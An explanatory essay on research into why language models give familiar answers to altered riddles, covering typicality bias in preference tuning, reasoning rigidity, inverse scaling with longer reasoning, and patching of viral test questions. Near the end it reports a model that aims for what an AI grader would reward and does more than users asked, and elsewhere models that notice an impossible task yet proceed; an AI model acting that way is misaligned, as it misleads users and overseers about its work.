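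An altered puzzle has both problems, since the question is rare and its correct answer is improbable after that wording. But OpenAI had already tuned both models as assistants before these 2023 experiments, so the results can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later stages. McCoy and colleagues left tuning for future work. They conjectured that pretraining matters more because it takes much longer. That argument is weak, since a fairly short period of tuning is enough to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

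A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview of OpenAI's o1. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, but it came back when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when all the words started with the same letter, o1 was worse at sorting them into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order. These results are now dated too, but they show that reasoning training didn't immediately remove the effect of probability.

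### Base models that correct the text

Base models provide better evidence about pretraining. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Two of the eleven winning tasks resemble altered puzzles. In Resisting Correction, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, even though it contains a misspelling, such as "prios" for "priors", or is a famous quotation with one word changed. In Memo Trap, the model must write a phrase that starts like a famous quotation but ends differently.

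In Resisting Correction, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, models are told to repeat a sentence that contains an odd word. Small models usually repeated the word, while larger ones more often replaced it with the normal one. Most of the models in the contest had only been pretrained, so a model can favour familiar text over the text in the question even without preference tuning.

Repeating a sentence is much simpler than solving a riddle, and the test only compared the probabilities of two possible next words. The examples before each question may also have misled the models, because they showed ordinary sentences with nothing to correct. Still, the failure resembles a recall error, and preference tuning can't be the cause in a model that hasn't been preference-tuned.

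Results for later models are mixed. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that all the models it tested got better at repeating flawed sentences when they reasoned longer. On Memo Trap, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it.

### How a taste for familiar text could add to the problem

Tuned models tend to give very similar answers when asked the same thing repeatedly. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) give an example where five requests for a joke about coffee all produce the one about the coffee that got mugged. They attribute much of this similarity to typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar text.

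*Verbalized Sampling* tests for this bias on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The estimated weight of this preference was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Familiar wording may also be clearer, so part of this could be a reasonable preference for good writing.

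The paper models the reward for an answer y to a question x as:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, π_ref is the probability that the starting model gives it, and α is the weight raters put on familiarity. (A noise term that depends only on the question has no effect on the result.)

Preference tuning tries to raise the average reward without moving too far from the starting model. The weight of the penalty for moving away is β. The ideal solution to this problem is well known. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The familiarity part of the reward contributes exp(α log π_ref / β), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. Together with the starting probability, this gives:

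π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

Suppose the starting model gives the stock answer a probability of 0.6 and the correct answer 0.4, and both earn the same true reward. If α = β, tuning squares the probabilities, giving 0.36 and 0.16. After rescaling, the stock answer has 0.69 and the correct answer 0.31.

The true rewards shouldn't be equal when one of the answers is wrong. If the correct answer earns more than about 0.81β extra, it becomes the more probable one. The table shows the stock answer's probability after tuning:

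| Extra reward for the correct answer | Starts at 60%, no typicality bias | Starts at 60%, α = β | Starts at 95%, α = β |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 69% | 99.7% |
| β | 36% | 45% | 99.3% |
| 2β | 17% | 23% | 98% |
| 6β | 0.4% | 0.6% | 47% |

With an extra reward of 2β, tuning largely fixes the error that started at 60% but makes the one that started at 95% slightly worse. If the formula is right, the same tuning could improve performance on moderately familiar riddles and worsen it on very famous ones. It could also help when the starting model favours the correct answer, because typicality bias strengthens whichever answer the model already favours.

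Zhang and colleagues developed the formula to explain repetitive jokes, stories and poems. Applying it to altered riddles is an inference, and nobody can calculate the size of the effect from the published estimates. Those estimates, 0.57 and 0.65, come from average probabilities per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Real training also doesn't reach the ideal solution.

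The formula applies separately to each full wording of an answer, and one answer can have many wordings. Suppose the stock answer has one memorized wording with a probability of 0.6, while the correct answer has four wordings with 0.1 each. Squaring gives 0.36 for the stock answer and 0.04 for the four correct wordings together, so the stock answer ends up at 90%. If the correct answer had a single wording with a probability of 0.4, the stock answer would end up at 69%. A memorized solution would therefore benefit more than one the model has to put into its own words. The effect would reverse if the stock answer were the one with many wordings.

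### Which stage makes the answers more alike

There is some evidence that preference tuning makes answers more alike. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarizes a study by Liu in which a common method of preference tuning reduced the variety of answers, while the earlier training on sample conversations preserved it. After tuning, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about popular misconceptions, each produced answers that all meant the same thing.

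*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also links preference tuning to less varied answers. It finds that training on examples can make a model's answers either more or less varied, depending on the model and the data.

Less variety isn't a fault when a question has one correct answer, since a model that gives that answer every time is better than one that gives it 60% of the time. These studies therefore support the idea that preference tuning strengthens a model's existing preferences, but they don't show that it strengthens wrong answers to altered riddles.

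### Why raters might miss an altered word

Raters can reward the correct answer to an altered riddle only if they notice the alteration. People often miss such changes. In 1981, the psychologists Erickson and Mattson reported that when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answered "two", although they knew the Ark was Noah's. In their first experiment, which used only four questions of this type, people missed the error about half the time.

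The usual explanation is that people match a question only roughly against what they remember. According to *The Moses illusion*, they inspect a word carefully only if something about it first seems wrong. Moses raises no suspicion because he and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water. The illusion disappears if the question mentions Nixon instead. Research listed by Carnegie Mellon University suggests that the rest of the question also contributes, by bringing the familiar story to mind so strongly that people overlook the mismatch.

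An altered riddle keeps nearly all the words of the original, and the new word is often of the same kind as the one it replaces, such as a different day of the week. A rater who sees the stock answer as one of two options may recognize it as the right answer to the famous riddle.

In the standard method, the difference in reward between two answers depends on how often raters prefer one to the other. If exactly half pick the stock answer, the rewards are equal and tuning doesn't change the starting probabilities. If more than half pick it, tuning makes the error more likely, even if the other raters avoid the mistake.

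The Princeton study doesn't clearly contradict this. People there did well on the altered riddles, but the study left out answers from people who already knew the riddle, who are the most likely to mistake the altered version for the original. The participants also had to work out their own answers, whereas checking someone else's answer could make the alteration easier or harder to notice.

Raters' working conditions could matter too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features, and that raters who are forced to choose may record a preference they don't have. It recommends letting raters answer "unsure".

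AI raters may also prefer familiar text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI judges preferred text that they found easy to predict, whoever had written it. Its own main finding is that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly changes which text it prefers as a judge. If so, any preference for predictable text probably comes mostly from pretraining.

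Few raters probably see altered riddles, since preference data consists mainly of ordinary requests. A model's behaviour on them is therefore probably a side effect of what raters preferred elsewhere. The Moses illusion explains why human checking might fail to correct recall errors, but there is no direct evidence that the illusion causes those errors.

### Comparing base models with their tuned versions

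The most direct way to settle the question would be to give the same altered riddles to a base model and its tuned version, but studies that do this are hard to find.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran a related experiment on cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement, in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each one separately on its own set of instructions and sample answers and on the other's. They trained each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, then measured 32 biases in every model.

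Models built on the same base model had more similar biases than models tuned on the same instruction data. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral and concluded that pretraining is the main source of the biases.

Their scores for the original models complicate that conclusion. One of the biases was belief bias, in which prior beliefs affect a judgement about whether an argument is valid. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias:

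| Measure | OLMo base | OLMo tuned | T5 base | T5 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, "valid" | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, "invalid" | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The base models showed almost no belief bias, while the tuned versions showed a lot, in one case in the opposite direction. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that tuning brings out. That is possible, but a base model could also score near zero because it doesn't follow the questions and so answers more or less at random. In that case, the low score wouldn't mean it was less biased.

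The experiment also trained the models on sample answers instead of using preference tuning, and the models are small and old. It supports the view that pretraining shapes later errors, but it can't show how raters' preferences further affect them.

A similar experiment with altered riddles would be fairly easy, because some developers publish their models from several stages of training. Li and colleagues read answer probabilities directly in their car wash tests, and the same method would work here. The typicality formula also makes a prediction that researchers could check. If the log-odds are the logarithm of the stock answer's probability divided by the correct answer's, then:

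log-odds after tuning = (1 + α/β) × log-odds before tuning − (extra true reward for the correct answer) / β

On a graph with one point for each riddle, typicality bias should produce a slope greater than 1, while a reward for correctness should move the points down. Other kinds of training could also steepen the slope, so the researchers would have to compare the model immediately before and after preference tuning. They would also need a question format that the base model can follow, since it might otherwise continue with another riddle instead of answering.

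### Whether the model is correcting a slip

Preference tuning could also cause recall errors by rewarding a useful habit. Users often mistype, and raters usually prefer a model that answers the question the user meant. A tuned model might then treat the change in an altered riddle as a mistake and answer the original riddle.

Giving the familiar answer is quite reasonable for some test questions. In one from Yan and colleagues, two cars start 300 kilometres apart and drive in opposite directions at 60 and 70 km/h, and the model has to say when they will meet. According to the answer key, they never will. In the original question, they drive towards each other and meet after about 2.3 hours. Someone who asks when two cars will meet presumably expects them to meet, so many people would assume the question contained a mistake.

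Yan and colleagues warned models that the problem was correct and should be taken literally, but this recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. GPT-4.5 improved from 26.6% to 37.2% on the altered problems, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking from 26.8% to 35.4%, but Hunyuan Turbo-S and MiniMax-Text-01 did slightly worse.

The results for problems with pictures were even less consistent. GPT-4.5's score on the altered versions rose from 17.9% to 40.7%, while Amazon's Nova Pro fell from 51.6% to 36.1%. There were only 57 pairs of these problems, so small differences mean little, but both changes are large.

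The warning combined two instructions, so it isn't clear why it helped. A model might improve because it no longer treats the wording as a typo, or because "take this literally" makes it read more carefully. A model could also correct the question despite the warning, as in Jang and colleagues' example of a model that dismissed an explicit statement as a typo. Testing the instructions separately would help explain the improvement, but it wouldn't help with models that ignore the warning.

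Even if a model is correcting apparent mistakes in a prompt, it may not have learned this from raters. In McKenzie and colleagues' contest, larger base models corrected misspelt words they were supposed to repeat. Most published text is spelled correctly and quotes famous lines accurately, so pretraining alone can teach a model to restore the usual wording.

Another useful test would be to ask the model to restate the riddle before answering. If it restates the altered version correctly but still gives the stock answer, it has reproduced the change without using it. If it restates the original, it has lost or corrected the change before answering. If it says it assumes the user meant the original, it is openly correcting what it takes to be a mistake.

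Tests of this kind on altered riddles are also hard to find. The closest is the prompt by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues that made models list what they were given before solving the puzzle. The prompt helped somewhat, but it also made models work in steps and check their answers, so we can't attribute the gain to the listing alone.

Whether a model states its correction matters to users, because they can't tell from the number alone whether the model corrected the question deliberately or made a recall error. A model that answers "about 2.3 hours, if you meant that the cars drive towards each other" has handled the odd question well, even if its answer doesn't match the answer key.

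## Whether scale and reasoning training removed the failures or moved them

Chat models now do much better on many of these questions than they did in 2024. The best score on SimpleBench, for example, has roughly doubled. But scores can rise for several reasons, and some of them may not help models answer everyday questions that nobody has published.

Developers may have reduced the weakness itself. If so, models should make fewer errors on new questions of the same kind as well as on the famous ones. A model that recommends driving to the car wash should also recommend towing a broken trailer to the repair shop round the corner.

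Developers may instead have fixed the failures by training on the published questions, deliberately or by accident. Error rates should then drop only on those questions, and the model would still get the trailer question wrong.

The failures could also have moved, becoming less common on the kinds of question that people have been testing but persisting or becoming more common on other easy questions. This is hard to establish, because older models may also have made an error that someone first notices in 2026. The best evidence would come from running older and newer models on the same tests.

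### Thinking mode on trivial puzzles

In May 2025, Jang and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, argued that reasoning training, often credited with the improvement, had made one kind of failure worse. They call it reasoning rigidity, in which a model correctly interprets an unusual condition but overrides it in favour of a familiar solution.

Their test has 80 altered puzzles and 84 altered maths problems. One puzzle is based on the problem of a full hotel with infinitely many rooms, where every guest moves along one room to free the first for a new arrival. In the altered version, a car arrives at a parking garage with infinitely many spaces, and the attendant has to make room for it. The garage is only partly full, so the driver can take any empty space.

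Four of the models could answer with thinking mode off or on. They tried each puzzle 16 times in each mode:

| Model | Puzzles right, thinking off | Puzzles right, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |

Three of the four models did much worse with thinking on. Each comparison uses the same model with thinking on and off, so size and generation can't explain the drops. But the 80 puzzles are variations on only ten ideas, so a different ten might have given quite different figures.

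The prompt told every model to reason step by step, even with thinking off, so the comparison is between a fairly short explanation and a long chain of reasoning. Fascendini and colleagues, by contrast, asked for the answer first. Perhaps a few written steps are better than either none or thousands of words. Running one model all three ways on the same puzzles would test this.

### Noticing the condition and overriding it

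In Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, a pair of rabbits breeds every month and so do its descendants. Jang and colleagues made the first pair permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the usual growth.

The researchers sort such failures into three kinds. In Interpretation Overload, the model keeps proposing new readings of a plain question and switches between them. In Input Distrust, it treats the question as containing a typo or translation mistake. In Partial Instruction Attention, it follows only some of the instructions, typically the last or most prominent. The rabbit answer could count as either of the first two, so these labels describe the reasoning better than they explain it.

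The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to check the first 15 paragraphs of each answer for signs that the model had detected the altered condition. By this measure, Qwen3-32B detected it in 84% of attempts with thinking off and 96% with thinking on, although its accuracy was much lower with thinking on. If that's right, the extra errors came after the model had interpreted the question correctly. But GPT-4o-mini only judged whether some of the text resembled the correct solution, and a chain of reasoning that tries many readings will probably touch on the right one.

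Jang and colleagues base most of their conclusions on a modified score that leaves out attempts in which the model didn't seem to notice the condition. This raises the scores of models that often miss it. On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct beats the reasoning model QwQ-32B by 40.9% to 39.1% on the modified score, but QwQ wins by 38.4% to 30.2% on plain accuracy. Plain accuracy is the better measure for someone who wants a right answer, because missing the condition is also a failure.

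Comparing QwQ with Qwen2.5 is also closer to a test of reasoning training itself, because Qwen2.5 is a similar model without that training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has had the same training whether thinking is on or off, so switching the mode only shows how longer reasoning affects its answers. QwQ did better than Qwen2.5. In the equivalent DeepSeek comparison, R1 did slightly worse than V3, at 50.6% against 54.0%, a difference within the margin of error. So there's good evidence that long reasoning hurt some 2025 models on these puzzles, but no good evidence that reasoning training did.

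OpenAI's o4-mini also complicates the argument. It got 29.5% of the puzzles right, about half of ChatGPT-4o's score, but it seems to have run at its lowest effort setting, at least on the maths problems, where its main results are identical to the low-effort scores in the appendix. At high effort, its accuracy on one set of maths problems rose from 26.5% to 38.5%, about the same as ChatGPT-4o's.

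### Wrong answers in the answer key

The maths results are less reliable than the puzzle results. GPT-4o-mini proposed five changes to each of 220 competition problems, o4-mini filtered the results and a person reviewed what was left, which reduced 1,100 candidates to 84. The paper prints six of these problems, and three of them have faulty answers:

- One asks for every real number x, other than 1, for which (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so the only answer is 3.
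- Another uses each number from 1 to 9 once, with six consecutive numbers in the numerator, and asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi). The key gives 1/36. Using 1 to 6 in the numerator gives (1×5×6 − 2×3×4)/(7×8×9) = 6/504, or 1/84, which is smaller.
- The third asks for the least value of a sum in which one term can be any number greater than 1. There is no least value, because that term can always get closer to 1.

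The researchers graded the maths by exact match, so a model that correctly answered 3 to the first problem would have lost the point. A model that reasons for longer is more likely to check for a zero denominator. Some of the drop on the maths problems, such as Qwen3-32B's fall from 43.4% to 29.6% on AIME competition problems, could therefore come from correct answers being marked wrong. Six examples are too few to tell how many of the 84 problems have this fault.

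Jang and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on original and altered AIME maths problems, cutting off its reasoning after 2,000 tokens and making it answer. Its accuracy rose from 29.6% to 51.5% on the altered problems but fell from 72.8% to 28.7% on the originals. Longer limits gave results in between. The reasoning that misled the model on altered problems also let it solve the hard ones, so just making it think less would do most users more harm than good.

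### Counting two pieces of fruit

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, appeared two months later. It varies the amount of reasoning across several levels. In the simplest task, the model has an apple and an orange and must count the fruit, so the answer is always two. The researchers inserted up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, or pieces of computer code, between the description and the question.

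Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. As its reasoning got longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on questions that included the probabilities and to about 80% on those that included the code. A model's written reasoning often turned to the irrelevant numbers, moved on to the simple answer and then went back to the numbers. The reasoning seemed aimed at using everything in the question, which is a sensible approach to exam problems.

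OpenAI's o3 was much steadier on the probability version, and its accuracy on the code version rose when it reasoned more. It struggled with questions framed like familiar problems. The researchers wrote 812 questions that resemble well-known paradoxes but have trivial answers. In one, a room of people has a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and the model must give the number of rooms.

Adding irrelevant statements to these questions tended to make models more accurate, most clearly o3. The researchers attribute this to the additions making the paradox harder to recognize. This is fairly good evidence that the models were relying on recall, because irrelevant statements would normally make a question harder. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse on these questions the longer they reasoned, and they often began by naming the paradox the question resembled.

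The result was similar in a task based on real data, where Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from details of their lives. Without reasoning, it relied mainly on hours of study, which is the best predictor in the data. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Including 8 or 16 examples of other students and their grades in the prompt largely fixed the problem.

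The experiments varied reasoning length in two ways. In the first, the prompt asked for a certain amount of reasoning, which could make a model continue after it had finished. In the second, the researchers set no length, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy with five distractors fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but only with the second method. A model may write more because it has already gone wrong and is stuck, so the extra length may not have caused the errors.

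Longer reasoning did no harm on ordinary arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant details added, and little harm on tasks from the earlier contest on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. The researchers conclude that making a model bigger and making it reason longer cause different failures. If so, results about one shouldn't be used to predict the other.

All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier. Claude Opus 4 and o3 were among the best available then, but their developers have since replaced them several times.

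### Newer versions on the same impossible tasks

Wu and colleagues tested successive versions of two leading models on the set of impossible tasks they published in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 objected and stopped on 44.5% of the tasks, and Opus 4.7 did so on 54.8%. The rates were 41.2% for GPT-5.4 and 45.5% for GPT-5.5.

The two developers' models improved on different kinds of task. GPT-5.5 gained 16 points on tasks with an unsuitable tool, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, but only one point on tasks that break an institution's rules, such as paying with a photograph of banknotes. Opus 4.7 gained three points on the tool tasks and 12 on the rule tasks. A general improvement in common sense should probably have raised scores on both kinds.

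Both newer models also identified the problem but went ahead anyway about as often as their predecessors did. Their gains came from tasks where the older version's answers contained no objection.

DeepSeek's models are the best example of a failure that may have moved. On the questions by Li and colleagues in which something has to be at the destination, DeepSeek R1 got 85% right and the newer V4 Pro got 96%. On the impossible tasks, the order was reversed:

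| Response to an impossible task | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Objected and stopped | 23.8% | 14.4% |
| Noticed but went ahead | 16.1% | 33.2% |
| No objection | 59.7% | 51.8% |

V4 Pro objected more often than R1, but it was also twice as likely to notice the problem and do the task anyway. The newer model was apparently better at recognizing what tasks require but worse at refusing impossible ones. The comparison is imperfect because the two models may have had different thinking settings, and V4 Pro may have been one of the models the researchers tried to fool.

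### Looking for patched questions

A direct test of patching would take a viral question that a model now gets right and ask it many times, alongside new questions with the same unstated constraint. If the model passed the viral question but failed the new ones, the developer probably patched the viral one. Published tests of exactly this kind are hard to find.

The one reasonably suspicious example of patching is still Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which in 2024 got the published Alice question right and an unpublished variant wrong. Nezhurina and colleagues produced the same pattern on purpose by training a small model on the published question, so patching can happen.

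At least one model, however, evidently learned something more general than the answer to the car wash question. Claude Opus 4.6 chose "drive" ten times out of ten in Opper's test, which came out four days after the question appeared on Mastodon, hardly enough time to train a model on it. In July, Opus 4.6 also answered all 16 of Li and colleagues' new destination questions correctly.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have trained the later Claude models specifically on this question either. If it had, they should have passed easily, but Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both recommended walking in some of the sessions Opper recorded, months after the question was publicized.

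GPT-5.4 got only 47% of the 16 destination questions right, so a model released after the original question went viral could still be unreliable on others like it. To know whether OpenAI had patched anything, we would also need repeated answers from the same model to the original question.

Kelly and colleagues found that the best models got nearly all single attempts right on new questions modelled on viral failures. This is broader evidence against patching, because the models should have done badly on the new questions if developers had only patched the viral examples.

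The same researchers could run something close to the missing test, because some of their 500 trial questions came straight from social media. They could give current models both those questions and the new ones, several times each, to see whether the viral ones are now easier. They would have to allow for how the new questions were chosen, since each one qualified only if it had made some model fail.

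### Size, generation and thinking in one table

People often credit an improvement to model size, model generation or thinking when all three changed at once. The table gives one comparison from each study. Except in the first row, positive numbers are accuracy gains in percentage points.

| What changed | Comparison | Change | Other two held fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Li and colleagues: Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-32B, car wash | Log-odds of walking fell by 7.9 (better) | Yes |
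| Generation | Fascendini and colleagues: GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, altered riddles | −3 | Thinking off in both, sizes unpublished |
| Generation | Wu and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, impossible tasks | +10 | Not known |
| Generation | SimpleBench: o1-preview to Claude Fable 5 | +40 | No |
| Thinking mode | Jang and colleagues: average of four models, trivial puzzles | −19 | Yes |
| Thinking mode | Yan and colleagues: average of two models, RoR-Bench | About 0 | Yes |
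| Thinking mode | *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*: Claude Opus 4, counting with irrelevant probabilities | −10 to −15 | Yes |
| Thinking mode | Tang: Claude Opus 4.6, BrainBench | +3 | Yes |
| Several at once | Malek and colleagues: GPT-4o to o3, altered puzzles | +55 | No |
| Several at once | Mukhopadhyay and colleagues: GPT-4o to o3, altered puzzles | +30 | No |

The largest gains come from comparisons in which several things changed at once. When researchers changed nothing except turning on reasoning, the results ranged from a clear loss to a small gain. GPT-4o and o3 differ in much more than whether they reason before answering, so we can't conclude from their scores that reasoning fixed the failures on altered puzzles.

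Thinking may still help. The tests that turned thinking on and off mostly used models from 2025, and the one recent model among them, Claude Opus 4.6, did slightly better with it on. Reasoning training could also have taught models habits that help even when thinking is off. There is still no test of a late-2026 model at several levels of thinking on both altered and ordinary riddles.

The evidence that larger models do better is weaker than the first row suggests. Qwen3-14B preferred walking more strongly than Qwen3-8B did, so the improvement with size wasn't steady. Jang and colleagues also tested four sizes of Qwen2.5, none trained for long reasoning. On the altered AIME problems, accuracy rose from 24.6% at 1.5 billion parameters to 51.5% at 7 billion, then fell to 48.5% at 14 billion and 45.8% at 32 billion. The last three scores are within the margin of error of each other, and the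 answer key has faults, but there's no sign that models larger than 7 billion parameters did better.

### The case that only a residue is left

Good evidence supports the view that scale and reasoning training removed the failures. The best models beat the human average on single attempts at the questions by Kelly and colleagues, even though the researchers had selected questions that at least one model had failed. Some models also answered the car wash question correctly before it could have entered their training data, and newer versions of Claude and GPT object to impossible tasks more often than older versions did.

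On this view, the next few model versions will mostly remove the remaining errors. Researchers also keep making the questions harder by selecting ones that fool current models, so new failures should keep appearing even as models improve.

This evidence is limited because nearly all of it comes from short questions that state the task explicitly. The newest models have had little testing on altered riddles, and GPT-5.4 did no better on them than GPT-4.1. The drop in errors on some tests doesn't show that newer models would do better on tests nobody has repeated.

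### Pictures, rare errors and what the user wants

If the failures moved, the most obvious place is questions with pictures. These questions account for most of the errors that Kelly and colleagues found, and extra reasoning helped less with them than with text.

*TuringSpace* (2026) tests models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the small visual puzzles websites use to keep out bots. The researchers read the full reasoning of some freely downloadable models that think at length. These models usually formed a wrong belief early and kept it, even after working out the correct solution.

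In 36 attempts, a model reached the correct solution and then rejected it. In about 32 of them, it relied on an assumption about how such puzzles work that nothing on the screen supported, and in about 31 it made up an observation. This looks a lot like the rabbit puzzle, where a model identified the plain reading and then rejected it. Because all 36 attempts were failures, they can't show how often long reasoning corrects a mistaken first impression.

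None of this proves that failures moved from text to pictures. Models may always have been bad at picture puzzles, and people may have started using them because the text questions had become too easy. Similarly, a model that fails one attempt in fifty will usually pass a single run, so the rare failures found by repeated testing may be what remains of a much larger number. That would fit a decline in failures better than a shift from one kind to another.

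Some users see the weakness in how models interpret requests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, wrote in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra has very high intelligence and very low wisdom, and that it has trouble working out what users want, a problem he had thought was in the past. He also complained that it tends to aim for what an AI grader would reward and to do more than the user asked.

Astra has the highest score on the exam by Kelly and colleagues, which uses short, explicit questions. If Mowshowitz is right, Astra is also unusually poor at inferring what a request leaves out. That would be a good example of a failure that moved, or at least one that didn't shrink with the others.

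Mowshowitz's review is one commentator's judgement, supported mainly by other people's impressions. He reports that most of the feedback was negative, and that nobody on the 30-person team at the media company Every who tried Astra switched back to it. But several people he quotes, especially those working on hard mathematics, like it a lot. Astra also scored 37.6% on alignment in one benchmark of professional work, four times the previous best score, partly because it asked permission before acting. Mowshowitz doubts that the benchmark measures alignment well.

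The complaint also covers more than the failures in the car wash test. Doing more than the user asked is a different mistake from failing to account for the need to bring the car, and a model could make one without the other. Li and colleagues' method could be extended to longer requests by keeping only those whose missing detail most people fill in the same way. Giving the same requests to several generations of Astra would show whether its judgement had got worse.
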